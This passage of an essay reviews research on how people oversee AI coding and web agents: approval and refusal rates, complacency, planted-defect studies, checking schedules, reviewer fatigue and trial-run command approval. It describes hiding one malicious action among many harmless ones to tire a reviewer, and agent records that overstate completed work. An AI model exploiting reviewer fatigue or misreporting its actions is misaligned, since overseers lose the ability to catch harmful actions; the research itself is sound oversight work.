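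Part of the gap between 39% and 3% may arise because a plan has many steps. Suppose that users object to each step 3% of the time, the same rate at which they refuse action prompts, and refuse the whole plan if they object to any step. If the objections are independent, users will refuse a 16-step plan 39% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁶), even though they are no more critical of each step than of a single action. Real objections aren't independent, and Anthropic doesn't report how long the plans are, so this only shows that the two rates aren't directly comparable.

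Repeated revisions could also raise the refusal rate. For example, if users accept 61 of 100 plans and every job ends with an accepted plan, the 100 plans cover 61 jobs. All 39 refusals could come from 13 of those jobs, with three refusals each. Users would then have refused 39% of plans, even though they accepted the first plan in 48 of the 61 jobs.

Refusing a plan is also easier than refusing an action. The agent hasn't started, so there is no half-finished work to sort out, and sending a plan back with a comment is a normal way to improve it. Users who turn on plan mode presumably want to discuss the approach, while many who answer action prompts just want the agent to get on with the job.

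The refusal rate is therefore good evidence that many users engage with plans, but poor evidence that they judge them accurately. In the convoy experiments, people who were given no reasons for the suggestions refused 20% of them in the first experiment and 49% in the second, but were about equally good at telling bad suggestions from good ones in both. The people who edited plans in He's study were also engaged, but they often changed the wrong things. To measure accuracy, someone would have to collect both accepted and refused plans, have experts look for faults without knowing what the users had decided, and compare the two sets. The comments users send with their refusals would help show whether they had found a fault or wanted something new.

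### Too little checking, or checking that fails?

In the second convoy experiment, people took longer over decisions they got wrong than over those they got right, whereas people who accept a bad plan because they haven't checked it should usually decide quickly. The group without reasons averaged 13.1 seconds on wrong decisions and 10.3 on correct ones, and the group with reasons averaged 15.2 and 12.0. The difference was statistically significant across the experiment, and it doesn't simply reflect a mixture of slow and fast participants, because the comparison was between decisions by the same people.

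Those figures include wrong refusals as well as wrong acceptances. For wrong acceptances alone, the gap was clearest in the group that got a reason. Its members took 14.4 seconds to accept a wrong suggestion and 11.3 seconds to refuse one. Wright and colleagues conclude that these acceptances were probably errors of judgement, not complacency. But only 12 people in that group accepted a wrong suggestion, and the gap could be due to chance.

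In the first experiment, the corresponding group took 6.1 seconds to accept wrong suggestions and 7.5 seconds to correctly refuse them. Perhaps the few people who still accepted wrong suggestions had given them little thought. The numbers are again small, as only 11 people made this error.

Differences between people also support both explanations. In the second experiment, people with a smaller working memory accepted more wrong suggestions, as expected if the difficulty was keeping the routes, hazards and messages in mind together. But people whose questionnaire answers suggested a tendency towards complacency also made more mistakes overall. Both relationships were fairly weak, and in the first experiment the questionnaire scores didn't predict how many wrong suggestions people refused.

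Wright and colleagues could have distinguished the explanations more directly. They recorded where participants were looking, but used the recordings to estimate mental workload. The recordings might also have shown whether people looked back at the commander's messages before accepting a wrong suggestion. Too little checking would be a likely explanation if they hadn't looked back, unless they remembered the messages, whereas accepting the suggestion after looking would mean that their check had failed. He and colleagues similarly counted how often people changed a plan but didn't report which parts they had examined.

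On the present evidence, some errors happen because people check too little, most plausibly those of the six people who accepted every wrong suggestion. More errors seem to happen because people check but still judge wrongly, especially when they review an AI agent's plans. Most of the people who could edit those plans put work into them, but they repaired few of the flawed plans and made some of the sound ones worse. They lacked a good way to recognise faults because a faulty plan looked much like a good one.

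The experiments may also have been easier than ordinary work because they gave people information that the administrator with the full file server doesn't have. The commander's messages contained everything needed to judge a route, and the people who edited the agent's plans could open a list of its possible actions and the rules for writing a plan.

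## Does complacency fit better when people watch an agent or check its finished work?

When auto mode removes the routine prompts, a Claude Code user is in much the same position as the people in the flight simulation. The agent continues unless somebody interrupts it, it usually succeeds, and the user has other work. The user can watch it live, check the result afterwards, or do neither. If complacency describes any kind of agent review well, it should be watching live or checking the result.

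People also have more finished work to check. Anthropic reports that auto-mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes proposed for a project. People who choose auto mode may have been more productive anyway.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that when people stop supervising each step, checking moves to the permissions they set beforehand and the records and results they inspect afterwards. Of the 63 public documents about agents they reviewed, 37 clearly described monitoring records, but only 6 clearly described points where a person or a policy could stop the agent, and only 2 clearly described ways to recover from a wrong action. They deliberately chose technically detailed documents, and companies may have safeguards that the documents don't describe.

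### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by how many sessions they have had. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rises to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it stops.

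Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This doesn't fit a simple account of complacency, in which people stop watching after a long run of successes, because they should then interrupt less often.

But the interruption rate can rise without anyone watching more closely. Someone who answers every prompt can correct the agent at the next one, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also give the agent longer jobs. Suppose a user interrupts on average once every 15 minutes of the agent's work. They would interrupt about 5% of turns if turns last 45 seconds, which was roughly the median, and about 9% if turns last 81 seconds.

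The most experienced users may have been unusual from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the mid-February report had averaged about five a day.

Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for half a million of them. In 32%, the user interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections; in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much; and in 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

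*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. These developers interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and the rate stayed stable throughout the study. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, and nine in ten ended within 90 seconds, which leaves little time for live monitoring.

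After a turn ended, about 46% of the developers' messages corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure, roughly ten times the rate of interruptions. Most of the correcting in these logs therefore happened when developers reviewed results.

Even so, pushing back that often doesn't keep faults out. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent had written more than 99% of the code that developers committed (saved to the project's history). It found 0.15 when the developer and the agent wrote the code together, and 0.12 when the developer wrote it alone. Developers pushed back about equally often in all three cases. The comparison covers different people and projects, and nobody knows how many of these weaknesses a careful reviewer would have noticed.

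Like approval rates, interruption rates don't show how many serious mistakes people caught, because nobody knows how many turns needed interrupting.

### Do people watch at all?

The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely monitored their agents live, and most never actively looked at the agent's reasoning. The researchers suggest this was because the developers gave agents small, mostly simple tasks. The agent finished quickly, so an occasional glance or a look at the final result seemed enough.

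Not watching an agent work may be a sensible choice. If the agent spends 20 seconds editing a file under version control, a developer who checks the change afterwards loses almost nothing. This would be complacency only under a standard that required the developer to watch.

The developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they kept monitoring the agent after delegating a task, and stepped in mainly when it departed from the task's intent, scope or direction. The two results may be compatible, since someone who glances at the screen now and then could reasonably say they monitor the agent.

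Many developers would rather have the agent check in with them. In the same survey, 65% wanted it to do so before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a smaller survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

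Other activities compete for people's attention. In interviews that preceded the experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, described below, one person said they scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked. Another said they had examined an AI system's work at first but stopped once they knew it was doing a good job. Both fit the attentional account of complacency. But these are people's recollections, and neither the interviews nor the logs include a known fault that somebody could have caught in time by watching.

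### Thirty-six programmers and a passing check

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted faults in finished work and recorded how people checked it. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python programming skills used a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent's edits went straight into the file. Participants could then read or change the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Each function had to pass hidden automatic tests before they could hand it in. They were warned in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functionality.

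Each participant did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a fault that made the tests fail in one, and had a defect that the tests didn't detect in one. The fault that made the tests fail came with a comment that pointed to the problem. Passing the tests was therefore a little like the green "OK" light in the flight simulation, which stayed on when the computer missed a malfunction.

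In one task, the agent wrote a function to total a member's charges, refunds and cancellations. The silent defect was that the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would total $50 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but trying a charge with an equal refund would.

People fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results, or 39%. This rate depends heavily on the defects chosen. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, but only 1 of 12 fixed a scheduling function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes.

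In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%), people rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when they failed as when they succeeded, so their confidence poorly predicted whether the code was right.

Dissanayake and colleagues also used the participants' messages, test runs and edits to work out how far each person got in checking the code.

| How far the check got | Tasks | Defect fixed? |
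|---|---|---|
| Only the required tests | 6 | No |
| A general extra check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 | No |
| A check of a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 | No |
| Evidence of the defect, which the person didn't recognise | 5 | No |
| Defect recognised, but not successfully fixed | 4 | No |
| Defect recognised and fixed | 26 | Yes |
| Defect fixed by another route | 2 | Yes |

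Hardly anyone accepted the agent's work after the required tests without checking further. The most common failure was a check that could not have exposed the defect, such as asking the agent to "check" its code without telling it what to look for. One participant, who ran some test cases and the required tests, said that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

How many of these misses count as complacency depends on how much checking people should have done. If one extra check is enough, only the 6 misses in the first row count. If people should have tested every requirement in the task description, 34 of the 43 count, because the person never produced evidence of the defect. In the other 9, the person had the evidence but misread it or couldn't repair the code. Even the count of 6 is uncertain, because somebody can read code carefully without leaving much trace in a log.

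### Does a failure make people check more?

People fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first round. After seeing how their first three solutions turned out, they fixed 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second.

The improvement is in the expected direction, because if experiencing reliability makes people check less, learning about failures should make them check more. But people were no more likely to make an extra check in the second round than in the first (91% compared with 92%). Their checks were better aimed, and they understood more of what they found. In the second round, they recognised the defect in 19 of the 20 tasks where they had produced evidence of it, compared with 11 of 15 in the first.

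Participants may have trusted the agent less, or learned what kind of fault to look for. One began to suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice with the tasks and the program could also have helped. Average confidence hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, which gives little support to the idea that people had become warier in general.

Overall, people fixed silent defects at about the same rate whether they came before the round's visible failure (about 39%) or after it (40%). Dissanayake and colleagues then divided the later defects by whether a task with correct code came between the visible failure and the defect. People fixed 12 of 24 (50%) when the defect came directly after the failure and 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between.

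This looks like a very quick version of the feedback loop in complacency research, in which a failure makes people more careful and a single success makes them less careful again. But only six people did those 11 tasks, and even if the tasks were independent, 1 success in 11 would be consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 41%. A test that allowed for the same people doing two tasks gave a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and the researchers call the result only suggestive.

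The published counts also differ by one. A 40% success rate across all 35 later tasks means 14 successes, but the two groups add up to 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%.

The theory doesn't easily explain the 9.1% either. If the effect of seeing a failure merely wears off, people should return to the 39% they managed before seeing it, not fall far below it. Part of the drop may come from task order, since the silent defect was always the last task of the round for these six people, or from which people happened to be in this group.

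People also had no time to build up the kind of trust that the flight simulation produced. The agent's first version was wrong in four of the six tasks, obviously so in two of them. A better test of experienced reliability would give people a long run of correct work before the defect, vary the length of that run, and record what they checked each time.

### Reading the agent's own record

Someone who returns to a finished job often has to rely on the agent's record of what it did. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this at Microsoft in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They used Magentic-UI, a web agent that displays its plan, a description of each action and screenshots, and ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company.

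In the first, people ran three jobs at once, and many wanted to leave the agent working and return later. One job was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

Another participant read in the record that the agent had added three items to a restaurant order and believed it, although the cart had only two. This person did check the work, but relied on the agent's account instead of looking at the cart. A different participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway. That is closer to complacency, because the person saw a reason to check and chose not to.

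The second study, which shared eight participants with the first, tested three ways of summarising a finished job. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, compared with 65% when they had a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was used for different jobs, which could explain the gap. But six participants accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable, much as people trusted tidy but faulty plans.

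For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the matching passages and screenshots in the record. Twelve new people each judged four finished answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
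| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average time when accepting a wrong answer | 252 s | 234 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the table, calculated from the published averages, show that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from people accepting more of the correct answers. They accepted the same number of wrong answers with both displays, but were more confident about them with the new one. The ticks on the checklist may have contributed. The researchers prepared it by hand from the agent's record, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick.

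The study had so few people that the faster error finding could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence could be anything from almost nothing to nearly two standard deviations. It also can't rule out a useful gain in accuracy.

### Not looking and not recognising

With the new display, people took about as long to accept a wrong answer as to identify one, so the missed errors were not mainly quick approvals. People often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, when the error was elsewhere. A soft five-minute limit may have made the two times more similar.

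The reviewers' only task was also to judge the answers, and they knew some might be wrong. In the flight simulation, people who only had to watch the gauges caught the failures very well, but these reviewers accepted 22 of the 48 wrong answers. Competing work therefore can't be the main explanation for their misses.

Time on task seems to be better evidence of complacency in *Looks Fine to Me*. People spent 10.8 minutes on average on the tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. But repairing the code and testing it again takes time, so the extra minutes could be a result of finding the defect as well as the reason people found it.

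Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. They rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they fixed the defect. Differences in skill between people can't explain this, so some misses probably came from checking less. However, they gave the ratings after the task, and finding a defect may have convinced them that they had been thorough.

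Looking longer doesn't guarantee a better check. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labeled as written by a language model but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. The six beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. A beginner may check as diligently as an expert and still not think of the refund that would expose the error. Regular users of AI agents should have had more opportunity to become complacent, but how much people used agents had no detectable relation to their success. With 36 people, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

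Watching an agent live is the task arranged most like the flight simulation, but the field data include neither a standard for watching nor a count of the faults people missed. *Looks Fine to Me* has both for people checking finished work, so the case for complacency is better supported there, though only for some of the misses. Complacency fits between 6 and 34 of the 43 misses, depending on how much checking reviewers should have done.

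## How much checking is enough?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a missed fault does not by itself show that a person monitoring automation was complacent. Someone with several things to watch can look at only one at a time, so even a person who divides their attention in the best possible way will miss some faults. To call anyone complacent, an investigator has to know the best rate of checking and show that the person checked less often than that.

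In 2003, Moray distinguished three kinds of monitor. A "eutactic" monitor checks at the best rate, a complacent one checks less often, and a sceptical one checks more often. Scepticism is also a problem, because each unnecessary check takes time from something else.

By the rough calculation given earlier, a person in the flight simulation who glances at the gauges every 20 seconds catches about half of the ten-second faults. That may not be often enough, or it may be exactly right if looking away more often would ruin the tracking. Parasuraman and colleagues didn't show that either group looked less often than it should have. To show that, they would have had to weigh the harm of a missed fault against the harm of a tracking error.

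Without a standard for how much checking is enough, investigators can apply the word "complacency" widely. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article by an aviation safety consultancy, reports that British rail investigators coded "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of accidents and incidents involving track workers since 2005. It also quotes Moray and Inagaki's warning that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

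### Looking as often as things change

Moray's best rate builds on work by the psychologist John Senders, who borrowed a theorem from communications engineering. If a signal contains no frequency above *W* cycles per second, 2*W* evenly spaced samples per second are enough to reconstruct it. Someone watching a pointer that swings back and forth once every ten seconds therefore needs to look at it about every five seconds, and twice as often if it moves twice as fast. In an experiment Senders published in 1964, five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days, and the frequency of their glances increased with the speed of the pointers almost as the theorem predicts.

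*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) repeated a later version of the experiment with six dials, 86 people and an eye tracker. Participants had to press a key whenever a pointer crossed a line. The fastest dial had a *W* of 0.48, so it needed 0.96 glances per second. People looked at it between 0.43 and 0.55 times per second in the two most different layouts. The slowest dial needed one glance every 17 seconds, and people looked at it at least twice that often.

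Whether these people neglected the fast dial, as they seem to have, depends on what they could learn from one glance. If they could see the pointer's speed as well as its position, *W* samples per second were enough, and they looked at the fast dial about as often as they should have. They caught only about half of the crossings, although watching the dials was their only task. That is poor evidence of carelessness, because crossings came about once a second and a key press counted only if it came within half a second of one.

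People also didn't look at fixed intervals. They were two to three times as likely to be looking at a pointer near the line as at one 45 degrees away. Eisma and colleagues describe an older model by Jaime Carbonell that allows for this, in which looking at one instrument means postponing the others. The risk of neglecting an instrument is the chance that it has crossed its limit multiplied by the harm that would cause. This risk grows with the time since the last look, and the best strategy is to look next at the instrument with the highest risk.

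*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* reports an attempt to calculate the best strategy for a flight simulation with one automated task, and to apply the result to data from earlier research. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, which supports the claim that their monitoring fell short. But they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency from growing trust should have made them less efficient. People can therefore monitor poorly for reasons other than growing trust.

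### A rule for action prompts

The sampling theorem doesn't carry over directly to AI agents. It applies to signals that vary smoothly, but a folder stays intact until a single command deletes it. Also, when an agent shows an action prompt, it waits for an answer, so the reviewer doesn't have to decide when to look. The reviewer still has to decide how much to examine before answering. Carbonell's approach is more useful for that, because it combines the chance of a problem with the harm it would do.

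Let *p* be the chance that a command would do harm, *L* the loss if it does, *q* the chance that examining the command would reveal the harm in time, and *c* the cost of examining it. Suppose that a person who doesn't examine the command approves it. Then:

expected loss without examining = *p* × *L*

expected loss with examining = *c* + *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L*

The second amount is smaller, and examining is worthwhile, when:

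*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

The table applies this rule to two commands, one that reformats source code under version control and one that deletes the customer exports. All the inputs are assumptions, including the value of the person's time, $60 an hour.

| | Reformat the code | Delete the exports |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm (*p*) | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that examining reveals it (*q*) | 80% | 50% |
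| Loss (*L*) | $20 | $50,000 |
| Expected saving (*p* × *q* × *L*) | $0.08 | $250 |
| Cost of examining (*c*) | $0.17 (10 seconds) | $5 (5 minutes) |
| Worth examining? | No | Yes |

It is sensible to approve the reformatting without checking it, even though one such command in 200 will cause trouble. Spending five minutes checking the deletion would be worthwhile even if its chance of causing harm were only slightly above 1 in 5,000. The two commands are about equally likely to cause harm, so the deletion warrants more checking almost entirely because the loss would be larger.

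The value of *q* depends on what the person does during the examination. Rereading `rm -r exports/2023` has almost no chance of revealing the Sunday job that empties the archive, so by this rule rereading it for that purpose isn't worthwhile, however large the loss. Asking the agent which scheduled jobs affect the archive has a good chance of revealing it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's standard was a list of every reading needed to confirm a diagnosis. The rule also weighs the effort of checking each item on such a list, and some items may not be worth opening.

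The rule leaves out the downside of refusing harmless commands by mistake. It also treats each prompt separately, although one check may cover several steps and a mistake in one step can spoil the next.

### Where to put the checks in a long job

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) modelled a job in which each step depends on the ones before. At certain points the agent pauses and the user confirms that everything so far is right. The user is judging steps the agent has already carried out, so this is result review partway through the job, even though the pause resembles an action prompt.

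The researchers first watched eight people use existing agents for five tasks each. When the result looked wrong, people usually went through the record step by step from the start until they found the error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check.

The model gives each step its own probability of success and assumes that once a step goes wrong, everything after it is wrong too. Suppose the user has confirmed the job up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. Let *V*(*i*) be the smallest expected time still needed from step *i*. The expected time with the next check at *j* is:

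*T*(*i*, *j*) = time to confirm

\+ P(steps *i* + 1 to *j* are all right) × *V*(*j*)

\+ the sum, over each step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, of P(first error is at *m*) × [time to inspect steps *i* + 1 to *m* + time to correct *m* + time to redo steps *m* to *j* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

*V*(*i*) is the lowest value of *T*(*i*, *j*) over all *j*. A program computes *V*(*i*) by starting at the last step, where nothing remains to be done, and working backwards. Zhou and colleagues leave out correction time when they search for the best schedule, because the user has to correct every error no matter when it is found.

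Their example has five steps, with success probabilities of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. If the first check comes after step 2, there are three possibilities:

| What the user finds | Probability | Time to inspect and redo | Expected time after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps are right | 0.49 | 0 | 3.22 |
| Step 1 is wrong | 0.30 | 1 + 2 | 7.51 |
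| Step 1 is right, step 2 is wrong | 0.21 | 2 + 1 | 5.48 |

The last column gives the time still needed from the last step known to be right. If step 1 is wrong, the job starts over, so the time still needed is the total being solved for, 7.51. With one unit added for the check, the total is 1 + 0.49 × 3.22 + 0.30 × (3 + 7.51) + 0.21 × (3 + 5.48), or about 7.5 units.

Putting the first check after step 1 instead gives 7.8 units, and putting it after step 3 gives 8.0. The best schedule therefore has a check after step 2 and, if that finds no errors, no other until step 5. The early check helps because the opening steps are the least reliable and their errors would spoil all the later steps. Checking after every step would take about 9.0 units, and checking only at the end about 9.7. These figures exclude the agent's first run through the steps, which takes equally long under every schedule.

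Zhou and colleagues then tested intermediate checks on 48 people, who each supervised simulated agents as they shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. The agents made errors copied from real failures. Compared with checking only at the end, intermediate checks cut the time to complete a task by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred them. The comparison doesn't show that the model chose the best places for the checks, since a single check halfway through might have worked as well.

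The model also assumes that a check finds every error, so *q* is 100%. In the preliminary study, people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Zhou and colleagues suggest updating the success probabilities as the agent succeeds or fails. But if an unnoticed error counts as a success, the program will space the checks further apart, much as people do when they learn to trust automation because they don't see its failures.

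A more basic limitation is that the model minimises time rather than harm. In the model, an error adds only the time needed to find it and redo the work, but the agent can't redo a deletion whose originals are gone. A designer could enter a very long redo time for the deletion, step 5 of the file server plan. The model would then favour a check just before that step, which would catch a bad copy. The check wouldn't catch the Sunday job, because every step of that plan succeeds and the loss comes afterwards.

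### A reviewer who tires

So far, one check has had no effect on the quality of the next. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption. An automated guard scores each of an agent's proposed actions for risk, allows the low-scoring ones and sends the rest to a person as action prompts. The person's reliability falls as the prompts add up:

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (number of reviews − capacity)

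A reviewer's reliability is 100% up to capacity, then falls to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reviews catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half of them at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

A dangerous action can get through if the guard allows it without asking or if a tired reviewer approves it. Sending more actions to the reviewer reduces the first kind of miss but increases the second, because each harmless action uses up attention the reviewer will need for a later dangerous one. Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions chosen to be difficult.

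| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In these simulations, reviewing every action was less safe than reviewing about two-thirds of them. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With a capacity of 25 and a guard that sends 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time.

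Turan used a formula to simulate how reviewers tire, rather than measuring it in people. A language model produced the guard's risk scores, and Turan labelled the actions by hand. Turan also tested how much reviewers disagree about what is risky, but the three reviewers were language models playing different roles. Turan acknowledges that the advantage of reviewing less follows from the assumed fatigue. If attention declined less steeply, or breaks restored it, reviewing everything could be safest.

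Existing measurements of people don't settle the matter. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but they were already missing most of them early on, so a curve that starts at 100% doesn't describe their performance. In Yan's experiment, people who got 10 prompts were no stricter than people who got 18, but 10 and 18 are both below most of the capacities Turan assumed. Fitting the curve would require placing dangerous commands at random positions in long sessions and recording how many people refuse them at each position.

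If people tire in roughly this way, *c* in the examination rule has to include the damage to later reviews as well as the minutes spent. This strengthens the case for letting the reformatting through. It could then also be a mistake to briefly check a moderately risky command when a much more dangerous one is likely to follow.

### Are people who approve nearly everything complacent?

A user can follow the rule perfectly and still approve almost every prompt. Suppose a user answers 100,000 prompts, of which 95% are like the reformatting and 5% like the deletion. The rule tells the user to examine only the deletions. Fifty of the 5,000 deletions are harmful, and the user catches 25 of them. The user also approves all 475 harmful commands among the reformatting jobs. Overall, the user approves more than 99.9% of prompts and refuses fewer than 5% of the harmful commands. Yet examining the reformatting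 jobs as well would cost about twice as much as it saved.

Even under this rule, the user has to read each prompt far enough to recognise a deletion, because otherwise they can't know which commands to examine. If that takes two seconds, it costs about three cents. Examining a deletion like this one saves $245 on average after the cost of the examination, so the two seconds are worthwhile if at least one prompt in 7,000 is for such a command. Someone who presses "approve" without looking is almost certainly checking too little on a machine where something valuable could be lost, though the same behaviour may be reasonable on a disposable machine, where *L* is close to zero.

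Claude Code users have therefore not been shown to be complacent, although they approve nearly all action prompts. Showing that they are would require knowing what they read, what further checks they could have made, and how much harm the commands could have done.

Users can also apply the rule correctly but with the wrong numbers. Suppose the administrator believes that a deletion like this one goes wrong once in 10,000 times, but the true rate is one in 100. The expected saving from examining it then seems to be $2.50, less than the $5 cost, so the administrator approves the deletion. Gemma Innes-Jones, whose 2012 conference paper Aerossurance summarises, prefers to describe such cases in terms of risk rather than complacency. She distinguishes people who fail to perceive a risk from people who perceive it and accept it.

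A few safe outcomes can easily produce such an underestimate. In 2015, a team of track workers near Doncaster walked back from a site while trains were running, and nothing happened. They assumed it would be safe to do the same after lunch, and had a near miss. The whole team later agreed that complacency was a factor.

Experience is an especially poor guide when losses are rare and severe. If one deletion in 100 does harm, about 60% of users will get through 50 deletions without any harm. Examining deletions stops being worthwhile when the risk is below one in 5,000, and a user relying on experience alone would need about 15,000 harmless deletions in a row to be 95% confident of that. For the reformatting, about 300 harmless cases in a row would justify no longer examining it. A good record can therefore justify approving low-stakes, reversible commands unexamined much sooner than it can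 justify approving deletions that way.

A reviewer who honestly underestimates the risk has still checked too little, because complacency is defined by behaviour, not by how sure the person felt. But the standard has to use the risk that a well-informed reviewer could have estimated beforehand, not whether harm followed. An administrator who relies on 50 safe deletions, and could have found out how the archive works in five minutes, meets the definition if the files are lost. An administrator who had no way to find out doesn't meet it, because *q* was close to zero for them.

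How much checking is enough also depends on whose losses are counted. An employee who approves the deletion may lose an afternoon, while the company loses $50,000 and its customers lose their records. If the employee counts only the afternoon, skipping the examination can be the right choice for the employee but fall far below the standard for everybody else. In Innes-Jones's terms, the employee may have perceived the risk correctly and accepted it for other people without asking them.

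## Does the choice of concept change the remedy?

When employees approve dangerous commands, their employer can train them, change the prompts, give them more information, or let a program decide instead. Which of these is likely to help depends on why the employees approved the commands.

People who have become complacent because an agent seldom visibly fails need to see it fail. Training people with failures worked in the process-control experiments, though only for the kind of failure they had experienced. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a similar approach for agents, planting known errors, or "canaries", in the agent's work. If a reviewer misses one, the employer can give them a break, a different task or more training. Anthropic's testers each met one planted error, but only as a measurement. In *Looks Fine to Me*, agent users fixed more silent defects after learning how their earlier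 solutions had turned out. This evidence is indirect, because practice could also explain the improvement.

If the problem is habituation, the remedy is fewer prompts, or prompts that vary in appearance. Varied warnings slowed the decline among students in the app store study, but those students weren't using agents. Yan tested giving agent users fewer prompts and found that they became no stricter, but no participant answered many prompts, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who answer hundreds.

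A reviewer who lacks a decisive fact needs better evidence, and this remedy has the most direct support from studies of agent users. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers approved far fewer unsafe requests when a linked summary showed the relevant earlier steps. But adding evidence doesn't always help. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, reviewers accepted as many wrong answers with added evidence as without it.

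If a plan is hard to imagine, a preview or trial run lets the reviewer see some of what they would otherwise have to predict. Participants in He and colleagues' experiment had neither when they judged the agent's plans, so the experiment can't show how much either would help.

The four remedies would do very different things for the administrator whose archive folder a scheduled job empties every Sunday.

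| Explanation | Remedy | Would it reveal the Sunday job? |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Experience of the agent's failures | Only if it leads the administrator to investigate the archive |
| Habituation | Fewer or more varied prompts | No, because the command stays the same |
| Missing context | Better evidence | Yes, if the evidence includes the server's scheduled jobs |
| A plan that is hard to imagine | A preview or trial run | Only if the trial includes those jobs and runs past Sunday |

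The wrong remedy can also appear to work. Failure training might lead the administrator to refuse the deletion only because they have become suspicious of commands in general. To detect this, an employer also has to count the harmless commands that people refuse.

### Approving a command by its effects

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested trial runs for single commands, with a language model as the approver. Its example, `make clean && make`, has the same problem as the `python3 setup.py` prompt described earlier. The command normally deletes old build files and then rebuilds a program, but its instructions are in a separate file and could also delete the source code and its history.

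Their system, Caper, handles each shell command in five steps:

1. It saves the state of the container, an isolated environment in which the agent works without network access.
2. It runs the command there and records what happens, but doesn't yet show the agent the output.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of file changes, attempted connections, output and reads of sensitive files such as stored passwords.
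4. A language model compares the report with the user's task, and allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changes. If not, it restores the saved state and tells the agent why.

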